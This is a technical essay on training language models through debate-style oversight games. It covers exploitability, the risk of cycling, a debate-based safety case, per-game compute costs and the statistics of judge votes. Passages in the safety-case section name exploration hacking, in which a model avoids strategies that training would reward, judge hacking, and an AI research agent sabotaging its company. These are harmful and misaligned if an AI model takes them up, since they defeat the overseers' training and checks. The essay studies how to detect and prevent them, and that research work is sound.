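# The compute cost of convergence diagnostics when the players are large language models

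## Oversight games and what it means for their training to converge

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training language models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes both models better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim, which they treat as empirical, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Where that holds, the honest debater wins, and a judge much weaker than the debaters can still reward correct answers. Debate is one example of an oversight game, in which language models compete, a judge scores them, and the designers want the equilibrium to reward honest or correct answers.

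In the original version, two debaters had the same role and a human judged them. More recent versions often split the roles. A proposer writes an answer with its reasoning, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer then replies. The judge is a language model, usually weaker than the players and frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while theirs change. It reads the transcript and decides whether the proposer wins. If the proposer receives a reward r between 0 and 1, the critic receives 1 − r. The rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing what either player should do.

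The argument for honesty applies only once neither player can do better by changing its strategy, a condition that game theory defines precisely. Earlier in training, a proposer can win with a wrong answer because the critic has not yet learned to find the flaw, and the reward then reinforces the wrong answer.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Let π be the proposer's policy and σ the critic's. A policy is a complete way of playing; for a language model, that means its weights together with the prompt for its role. Let u(π, σ) be the proposer's expected reward when the two meet, averaged over questions and over the randomness in what the models write. The proposer's best response to σ is the policy π′ that makes u(π′, σ) as large as possible. The critic's best response to π is the policy σ′ that makes u(π, σ′) as small as possible. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if each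 policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Exploitability measures how far a pair is from that state:

exploitability(π, σ) = max over π′ of u(π′, σ) − min over σ′ of u(π, σ′)

Adding and subtracting the current reward u(π, σ) splits this into two gains. The proposer could gain max u(π′, σ) − u(π, σ) by switching to its best response, and the critic could gain u(π, σ) − min u(π, σ′). Neither gain can be negative, because a player can always keep its current strategy. Exploitability is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives this property as the reason exploitability is widely used. In two-player constant-sum games, exploitability is also called the duality gap, as in *ApproxED* (2023).

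Suppose a proposer wins 60% of the judge's votes against the current critic. A newly trained critic lowers that to 45%, and a newly trained proposer wins 70% against the old critic. Exploitability is then at least 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, of which 0.15 is the critic's possible gain and 0.10 the proposer's. Published figures may define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and the game-research library *OpenSpiel* (2019) call this sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for the average per player, which would be 0.125 in this example.

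The maximum and the minimum are taken over every policy a player could have. In a small game, a computer can find them by searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and intractable for the no-limit game, which has about 10^160. A debate in free text is no easier. Anyone who measures the exploitability of a language model therefore has to find a particular opponent, and the result is only a lower bound. An opponent that wins more proves that a gap exists, but a gap may also exist when the opponent fails, because that opponent may have been too weak.

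### Why a steady win rate settles so little

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the difficulty. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and a model trains against its own latest copy. If the copy always plays rock, the model learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the model draws with itself and scores 50%. A model that plays each move a third of the time, which is the game's only equilibrium, also scores 50% against itself, so the logged scores of the two runs would be identical. But the pair that always plays rock has the maximum exploitability, 1 − 0 = 1, because paper beats either player every time. The equal mixture has the minimum, ½ − ½ = 0, because no opponent does better than break even against it.

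Games against older checkpoints can expose the cycle, but only if they include the right ones. Each cycling checkpoint always beats its immediate predecessor and always loses to the one before that, so testing against the predecessor alone suggests progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. It also proves that every symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive game, where each agent has a rating and the ratings decide the outcome, and a cyclic game, where wins against some opponents come with losses against others. Self-play works well when the transitive component dominates. How much of each component debate has is an empirical question. Irving and colleagues hoped training would be stable, but worried about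 a cycle in which agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest fluctuation.

Learners that change strategy smoothly can cycle, as can crude ones that jump from one pure strategy to the next. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves this for "follow the regularized leader", a broad family of learning rules that includes gradient descent. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every available move, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The players' average behaviour over time still approaches equilibrium. So does their average payoff, since each player's regret (the shortfall against its best fixed strategy in hindsight) shrinks towards zero. A win rate smoothed over many training steps could therefore settle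 at exactly the equilibrium value while the players kept circling. Convergence of the average is little help to a developer who deploys one checkpoint rather than the average of them all. The theorem covers continuous-time learning in games with finitely many moves, so cycling is a risk for language models, but the theorem doesn't show that it will happen.

A game between a proposer and a critic also lacks the symmetry that keeps the rock-paper-scissors score at 50%, so its self-play win rate can level off at any value. A win rate that stays at 70% might mean that the players have reached equilibrium, are cycling, or are still improving at the same pace.

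### What the safety case needs

The UK AI Security Institute has worked out in detail why this matters. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why people should accept that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The sketch has four key claims:

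1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in its setting.

The second claim applies only to systems for which the first is true. Convergence is also worth little without the second claim, because if the judge has systematic errors, a perfectly converged pair of players may just be very good at judge hacking, that is, at winning through those errors rather than through a better answer.

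Buhl and colleagues split the equilibrium claim into three parts: an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists, training has reached a local equilibrium, and this local equilibrium is approximately a global one. At a local equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change to its weights. A global equilibrium is a much stronger condition, because neither player can gain by switching to any other policy, including policies that training never came near. Since the equilibrium is over policies, it is not enough for both sides to have argued well in a particular debate.

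The proposed evidence for the local claim is only that returns from further training are diminishing and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Diminishing returns are easy to observe, but the cycling player from the last section would show them too, in the sense that its self-play score never changes. For the step from local to global, the main worry in the sketch is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. Two of the suggested checks directly concern exploitability. One draws n samples from a trusted model and keeps the best, to estimate how much reward extra exploration could still find. The other freezes the proposer and trains the critic further by adversarial reinforcement learning. If the proposer's reward does not fall significantly, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

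In the notation above, this second check is meant to estimate min over σ′ of u(π, σ′). That is the critic's half of the formula, so the check doesn't measure what a better proposer could gain. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees about exploration, and this is a major gap.

The sketch's intended protocol is prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them, over several levels of recursion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about how close to equilibrium is close enough. Under the theorem's assumptions, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium in which the players' possible gains stay below ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the recursion and ρ measures how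 strongly an error in the subclaims can affect the main claim. One of the paper's examples uses ρ = 4. With that value, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.02, which allows errors on up to a tenth of the questions, the permitted gain is 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. This condition is sufficient, and a real game may well tolerate larger gains, but it is a demanding standard for any measurement that relies on sampled games.

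The theorem also uses a different kind of equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the follower plays a best response to it. With the prover as leader, the test is how well it does against the strongest reply, so the critic's side of exploitability matters most. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer should make several updates to the critic for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response.

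A newer debate protocol aims to make the problem easier by changing the game itself. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that honest play is a dominant strategy under their protocol, meaning that it is the right choice whatever the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, which is why its players can cycle through strategies indefinitely. Li and colleagues state that training for dominant-strategy equilibria is much more stable and tractable in practice, but their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs. Even under such a protocol, a developer would have to check that training had found the dominant strategy.

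### Two studies that trained the players

Most of the evidence on how these games behave in training comes from two studies that used mathematics problems, where researchers can check the judge against an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) One set of weights played both roles under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

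The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. In the main version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic gave one critique; a longer version added a rebuttal. Both players reasoned in private before writing the text that the judge saw. The judge cast eight independently sampled votes per game, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If the proposer won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic was penalized for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and either player lost reward for a badly formatted response. Because of these penalties, the two rewards don't always sum to one, so exploitability has to be the sum of each player's own possible gain.

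Kenton and colleagues gave each role about half of each training batch. This is simpler than the critic-heavy schedule that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend, but it gives less reason to expect that the critic stayed close to a best response. Because a self-play win rate can be stable while both players are still changing, Kenton and colleagues also ran games between checkpoints.

Wells and colleagues (2026) used smaller open-weight models. Their debaters were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and their judge was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though in some further runs the Qwen model also judged. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A proposer answered and a critic responded; in a longer version, the proposer then gave a rebuttal and the critic replied last. Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 questions, 512 in all.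 Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this study as concurrent work, point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered the dataset before training began, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments). A plateau in accuracy is harder to interpret in such a setting, since the players may have stopped improving because they had nothing left to learn from the questions.

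Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for players like these, so developers must rely on four families of convergence diagnostics. Training logs record rewards, win rates and the judge's behaviour in games already played during training. Cross-play matches checkpoints from different points in training against each other to see whether later players beat earlier ones and whether any cycle appears. With stand-in attackers, developers look for a stronger opponent by sampling many outputs or by prompting, without changing any weights. A trained best response, the method Timbers and colleagues used on poker, chess and Go, involves freezing one player and training an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. This method comes closest to the exploitability formula but requires a separate training run.

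## What one judged game costs

Reading training logs requires no new games, but the other three families of diagnostics do, so the price of a game determines what a developer can afford to measure. A poker program can play a hand for almost nothing, but a debate between language models costs money in proportion to the number of tokens the models read and write.

### The cost formula

Before each turn, a player reads its instructions, the question and the debate so far. It then writes private reasoning, if the protocol allows any, and a visible turn. When the players have finished, the judge reads the visible transcript and writes a verdict, and it does so again for every vote. The cost of a game is therefore

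cost = (a·R + b·W), summed over both players, + V × (a′·R′ + b′·W′)

R is the number of tokens a player reads over the whole game, W is the number it writes, and a and b are the prices of reading and writing one token. Primed letters are the same quantities for one verdict by the judge, and V is the number of votes. W includes hidden reasoning. Google, for example, charges its output price for the "thinking tokens" of its Gemini models. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, uses a similar formula for judge costs but adds a multiplier for failed calls that have to run again. It warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget.

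The prices depend on how much arithmetic the model does. In a forward pass, a model processes text without changing its weights. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), this takes about 2NT floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens. The factor of two is there because each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these, N is the number of active parameters, as in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026).

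Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. This pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, it must calculate gradients for both the weights and the model's intermediate results. A training step therefore takes about 6NT operations. The players must also write a debate before they can train on it, so a token that a model processes during play and then trains on takes about 8N operations in total. The same token takes 2N operations in a game used only for measurement.

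### A worked estimate

Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of their longer protocol. They trained on Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for training open-weight models. A debate had six passages: private reasoning and a first turn from each player, then the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's final reply. With a cap of 768 tokens per passage, the players wrote at most about 4,500 tokens. They read about 10,000, because a player must read its instructions and the earlier text again for every new passage. Training covered about 8,000 tokens, roughly 3,500 for the proposer and 4,200 for the critic. This is more than the players wrote, because each player's training sequence also contains its instructions and its opponent's turns.

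| | Tokens per debate | Price per million tokens | Cost per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.0012 |
| Writing | 4,500 | $0.30 | $0.0014 |
| Training | 8,000 | $0.36 | $0.0029 |

The last column, calculated from their figures, adds up to about 0.54 cents per debate. A training step of 512 debates would cost $2.78. Wells and colleagues rounded the token counts for a whole step to 5 million, 2 million and 4 million, and estimated about $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. They had at first forgotten that each question needs a group of eight debates, and correcting this raised their estimate by about an order of magnitude. Testing four configurations three times each would cost about $3,000.

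An evaluation game has no training row. Wells and colleagues don't give a price for one, but their figures imply $0.0012 + $0.00135, or about a quarter of a cent, which is 47% of the cost of a training game. A developer could play about a thousand evaluation games for the price of one training step.

The operation count suggests a bigger saving. An evaluation game needs only 2 of the 8 units of arithmetic in a training game, a quarter rather than a half, if each player's earlier text stays in memory so that no token goes through the model twice during play. The two figures differ because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, loading its weights from memory for each. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes writing as limited by memory bandwidth. All the sequences in a batch share one loading of the weights, so the loading time per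 token falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. This makes thousands of evaluation games played together cheaper per game than a few dozen, at least for a developer who rents hardware rather than paying per token.

For training, operation counts are a better guide to time. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, a model that needed about 2.01 times the operations of its baseline took 2.07 times as long per step. Tinker's prices also matched the rule here, since a training token cost exactly three times as much as an input token.

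The estimate of a quarter of a cent per evaluation game leaves out the judge. It counts only the six passages of 768 tokens that the players write and the prompts they read. At full length, the four visible turns and a short instruction would give the judge about 3,300 tokens to read. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which Tinker no longer offers, but Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists another model with 8 billion parameters at $0.195 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the transcript once would cost about 0.06 cents and raise the cost of an evaluation game by about 25%.

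### When the judge costs more than the players

Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to think step by step in detail for each of its eight votes. In the single-player baseline, where the judge sees a solution but no critique, they found that its visible responses were about 3,000 words long early in training. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough conversion of 0.75 English words per token, which makes 4,000 tokens per vote and 32,000 per game. Mathematical notation usually needs more tokens than prose, so the true number was probably higher.

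Google's list prices give an idea of the cost, though Google DeepMind doesn't pay them for its own experiments. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a later model in the same line as the judge, costs $1.50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output for eight votes would cost 4.8 cents. The players belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* gives an output price of $2.50 per million tokens for that class. A proposer would have to write about 19,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, for its output to cost as much as the judge's.

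Most of the cost of a reasoning judge comes from the tokens it writes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) broke down the cost of a DeepSeek model that graded answers against lists of criteria. Output tokens made up 79% of the cost when the model judged one criterion at a time and 88% when it judged the whole list at once. Shortening the judge's output therefore saves much more than shortening the transcript it reads.

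The training procedure can raise the judge's share further. Kenton and colleagues chose one turn of the game at random, sampled the earlier turns once, and sampled several alternatives for the chosen turn. When they trained the critic, they reused one solution for several critiques. The proposer therefore generates fewer tokens, but the judge still casts eight votes on every critique.

The judge's token use also changes during a run. In the single-player baseline, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, which reduces eight votes from 32,000 tokens to about 5,300. A token budget based on the first few games could therefore be several times too high for later checkpoints. The evaluations also became more superficial as they got shorter, so the reduction wasn't a gain in efficiency. Kenton and colleagues don't report how response lengths changed for debate with the standard judge.

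Whether the judge costs more than the players depends mainly on the price of the players. Suppose a judge with 8 billion parameters writes eight verdicts of 4,000 tokens at Thinking Machines' price of $0.60 per million output tokens. The verdicts would cost 1.9 cents per game, more than seven times what Wells and colleagues estimate the players cost in an evaluation game. If the players were so large that they cost 17 cents per game, the same judge would account for only a tenth of the total. A stronger judge could still cost more than those players. Wells and colleagues think that AI companies may want to use frontier models as judges. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 32,000 tokens of verdicts would cost $1.60 per game. A thousand games would cost $1,600, excluding the cost of the players.

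### Verdicts of a single token

A developer can avoid nearly all of the judge's writing by asking for a one-token verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many systems report the logarithms of these probabilities. In an example from *TrustJudge* (2025), a judge scoring an answer from 1 to 5 gave a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. A sampled vote would have returned only one of these scores. With two possible verdicts, the probability of the "proposer" token is the share of votes the proposer would win if the judge voted infinitely many times, provided the votes are sampled from the unmodified distribution. A single reading of the transcript can therefore replace repeated voting.

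*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters this way, with a reward that was a function of the judge's confidence in the side a debater defended. With the 8-billion-parameter judge above, reading a 3,300-token transcript once costs about 0.06 cents, a thirtieth of the price of writing eight long verdicts.

A judge that gives a quick verdict does not write out its reasoning first. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, measured how this affects the accuracy of small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, in deciding whether an answer was correct. Thirteen of them gave verdicts both within 10 tokens and after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on mathematics, but reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks, with a largest gain of 23 percentage points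 on a single dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge in the study by Wells and colleagues, scored 86.8% with quick verdicts and 83.7% with reasoning, averaged over all eight datasets.

These numbers are less encouraging for debate than they look, because Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the reference answer. On a mathematics problem, the judge mainly had to compare two results. A judge in an oversight game has no answer key and must work out whether the critic's objection is right. Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to that situation when they turned off their judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Eight votes from this judge use about 530 tokens, a sixtieth of the 32,000 above. In the two-turn game, its agreement with the answer key held up much less well during training than the standard judge's. Adding a rebuttal nearly restored the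 proposer's accuracy, so some of the compute saved on the judge went into a longer debate.

Log-probabilities also don't help much with a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The verdict usually follows from the reasoning already written, so the probability of the last token is little help in estimating how other chains of reasoning would have ended. That estimate still takes several votes, and how many are worth collecting depends on statistical noise.

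The judge's verdict defines the reward u(π, σ), and with it every best response, so two players could be at equilibrium under one judge and highly exploitable under another. If a developer trains with a careful judge and uses a quick one only for the diagnostics, the diagnostics measure convergence in the original game only to the extent that the two judges' verdicts match, including on the unusual transcripts that a stronger attacker would produce.

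### Larger models, longer reasoning and more turns

Thinking Machines retired both of Wells and colleagues' models in June 2026. The closest current match for their players is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also has about 3 billion active parameters. It costs $0.45 per million tokens for reading, $1.335 for writing and $1.177 for training. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model with 104 billion active parameters, the prices are $6, $25 and $32 respectively. The table applies these prices to the four-turn game and two variations of it. It assumes 768-token passages unless a row gives another length, and excludes the cost of the judge.

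| Players and game | Evaluation game | Training game | 100 steps of 512 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and prices | 0.26 cents | 0.54 cents | $280 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, same game | 1.1 cents | 2.0 cents | $1,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, eight turns | 2.5 cents | 4.2 cents | $2,200 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 16,000 tokens of private reasoning per player | 7.9 cents | 12 cents | $6,300 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, same game | 17 cents | 43 cents | $22,000 |

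The evaluation game costs between 40% and 64% as much as the training game in every case. The figure is above half for the Qwen model because Thinking Machines now charges more to generate a token with that model than to train on one. These prices are for training a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Kenton and colleagues trained all the weights, which needs more memory and may cost more.

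Extra turns are expensive mainly because each one requires reading the whole debate so far. Going from four turns to eight raises the number of tokens written from about 4,600 to 7,700, but more than triples the number read, from 10,000 to 33,000. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less when it is used again. In the four-turn game, about 7,000 of the 10,000 input tokens are text that the same player has already read or written. Thinking Machines' discount for stored text lowers the cost of the evaluation game from 1.1 to 0.8 cents. Other providers' discounts can be much larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's input prices as $8 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 per million for stored text.

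The discount doesn't apply to tokens the model writes, so the cost of private reasoning is harder to reduce. Even if the service stores all the earlier text, an evaluation game with 16,000 tokens of reasoning per player still costs 5.4 cents, almost seven times as much as the short version with the same discount. Wells and colleagues' figure of a quarter of a cent depended on a cap of 768 tokens, which would severely limit a current reasoning model on a hard problem.

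The rule of 2NT operations also becomes less accurate at these lengths, because it ignores the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* gives a fuller formula, in which this work grows with the square of the text's length. For a typical dense model with internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, it adds about 8% to the computation needed to read 4,000 tokens and about 80% at 40,000. Thinking Machines charges for some of this extra computation, so training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its longest context costs $2.14 per million tokens instead of $1.177.

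The choice of model affects the cost more than any of these details. The four-turn game would cost about a third of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current text model, and about 33 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google halve their prices for work that can wait. This discount suits evaluation games better than training, although each turn still has to wait for the one before it. A developer who trains its own model can't save money by switching to a cheaper one, because the diagnostics have to test the model it intends to deploy.

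## Statistical noise in judged outcomes

If a developer runs 400 games and the proposer wins 53% of them, another 400 games between the same two players could easily give 49%. The win rate varies because some questions suit the proposer better than others, the players write different text each time, and the judge can reach a different verdict on the same transcript. Convergence diagnostics often look for gaps of a few percentage points, so the number of games they need depends on the size of these three effects.

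### Questions, generations and votes

If a developer draws n questions, plays m games on each and collects k votes on each game, the variance of the measured win rate is

variance = σ_q²/n + σ_g²/(n·m) + σ_v²/(n·m·k)

Here σ_q² measures how much the proposer's chance of winning differs between questions, σ_g² how much it differs between games on one question, and σ_v² how much votes on one transcript differ. The standard error is the square root of the measured win rate's variance. The measured win rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one in about 95% of repetitions.

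*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a two-part version of this formula for ordinary benchmarks, which have questions and answers but no judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends it to prompts, judges and repeated calls. More votes reduce only the last term, and more games per question reduce only the last two. With 64 questions, the variance cannot fall below σ_q²/64, however many games the developer plays.

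The question term is unnecessary if the developer cares only about those 64 questions. But a claim about equilibrium covers all the questions the players might face, so the term is needed here. In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy and show that the two need different error estimates. The question term is easy to overlook because a training curve measured on the same validation questions at every step doesn't show it. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the jitter in such a curve reflects only the randomness in the model's answers.

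A small pilot can estimate all three variances, for example with 100 questions, two games on each question and four votes on each game. Disagreement among votes on the same transcript gives σ_v². The remaining difference between games on the same question gives σ_g², and the remaining difference between questions gives σ_q². The votes must be separate samples. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had judges score the same answers repeatedly, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were copies of earlier responses, stored by the service that relayed the requests. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

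### How many games a measurement needs

With a new question for every game and one vote per game, each result is a win or a loss. The three variances then add up to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, and this is never more than 0.25. The number of games needed for a given margin of error is therefore at most

games = 0.25 × (1.96 / margin)²

Comparing two win rates takes more games, because both are noisy. A cross-play matrix has one cell for each pairing of checkpoints. To detect a difference δ between two cells, a developer needs

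games per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. The table shows the cost of these sample sizes using two of the earlier estimates for the four-turn game, 0.26 cents with the players that Wells and colleagues used and 17 cents with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither estimate includes the cost of the judge.

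| Measurement | Games | At 0.26 cents | At 17 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win rate, ±5 points | 385 | $1 | $65 |
| One win rate, ±2 points | 2,400 | $6 | $410 |
| One win rate, ±1 point | 9,600 | $25 | $1,600 |
| Difference between 50% and 53% | 4,350 in each of two cells | $23 | $1,500 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games, and so four times the compute. Even when games take little compute, researchers often accept wide margins. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents in a badminton simulator and played 200 rallies per cell, which gives a margin of about ±7 percentage points for an even match. That is enough to find a strong cycle, but not to tell slow improvement from no improvement.

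Exploitability is a difference between two win rates. With 400 games for each, the earlier example's estimate of 0.25 would have a margin of about ±0.07. The limit of 0.00008 in the prover-estimator example is far too small to measure in practice, because it corresponds to 0.00004 in win rate, and measuring a win rate that precisely would take around 600 million games.

### How many votes to collect per game

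Let c_game be the cost of producing a transcript and c_vote the cost of one vote. If every game uses a new question, question and generation variance combine into a single variance between games, σ_b² = σ_q² + σ_g². A budget B pays for B/(c_game + k·c_vote) games, so the variance of the win rate is

(σ_b² + σ_v²/k) × (c_game + k·c_vote) / B

Extra votes make the first bracket smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best number of votes:

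k = √(σ_v²·c_game / (σ_b²·c_vote))

Suppose the judge votes for the proposer with probability 0.9 on half of the transcripts and 0.1 on the other half. Then σ_v² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and σ_b² = 0.4² = 0.16. If a transcript takes as much compute as four votes, the best k is √(0.09 × 4 / 0.16) = 1.5.

With 400 games, moving from one vote per game to eight reduces the standard error only from 2.5 points to 2.1, because extra votes don't reduce the 0.16. It also raises the compute from the equivalent of 2,000 votes to 4,800. The table shows other ways to use the compute of 4,800 votes.

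| Votes per game | Games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 800 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 600 | 1.7 points |
| 8 | 400 | 2.1 points |

The best number of judge votes per game depends on how much the players cost. A 4,000-token vote from the 8-billion-parameter judge in the last section costs about 0.24 cents, roughly as much as one of Wells and colleagues' evaluation games, so a single vote is best there. If the players cost 17 cents per game, the same judge should vote about six times.

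Judges' consistency varies a great deal in practice. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the votes went against the majority, close to the 10% in the example. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the tasks had rates above 20%. The models were older, and Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so part of the inconsistency may be a preference for one position.

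A stronger judge can be much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 transcripts eight times each, deciding whether an agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the transcripts, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. If a debate judge were that consistent on evenly matched games, σ_v² would be about 0.02, and a developer would want only two or three votes, even with players costing 17 cents.

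Yagubyan recommends many more votes, finding that 11 were needed for the majority to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. That figure applies to deciding who won a single game, whereas a diagnostic averages over many games, so errors in single votes largely cancel. Training is closer to Yagubyan's case because each response receives its own reward. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight votes to smooth that reward, so their choice doesn't show how many votes an evaluation needs. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also concerns individual scores, and proposes giving extra votes to the items whose scores are most uncertain, to limit the worst error on any one item.

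For estimating averages, asking new questions usually works better than repeating old ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing found that asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, for new wordings of the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar optimum for dividing judge calls between new items and repeats.

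Setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its sampling, to zero removes vote noise but can increase the variance between games. In the example, it would turn the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 1 and 0. Vote variance would fall from 0.09 to zero, but the variance between games would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, leaving the same total as a single vote at the original temperature. Miller advises against it for this reason and because it can shift the average. If a judge's probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the win rate would rise from 67% to 75%, and the diagnostic would measure a different game from the one the players trained on.

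### Repeated questions and paired comparisons

Developers often play several games on each question, and treating those games as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. With m games on each of n questions, the equivalent number of independent games is

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from questions. Wells and colleagues' training batch had 64 questions with eight debates on each. If the proposer's chance of winning were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, ρ would be 1/3, and those 512 games would be worth only about 154. The standard error would be 4.0 points instead of 2.2.

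Kenton and colleagues give a probability of 0.9987 that debate reached a higher peak accuracy than the single-player baseline, but their calculation treats several attempts at one question as independent. They acknowledge that this makes the probability overconfident and that a proper correction would first average the results for each question. Miller found a similar dependence in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for related questions made the standard errors three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for such dependence by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the error.

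Repeated questions are an advantage when the aim is to compare two players. If two critics face the same proposer on the same questions, the developer can subtract their results question by question, and the difficulty of the questions largely cancels. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the two players. σ_A² and σ_B² are the players' variances within a question, including vote noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of games they play per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no noise within questions, Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

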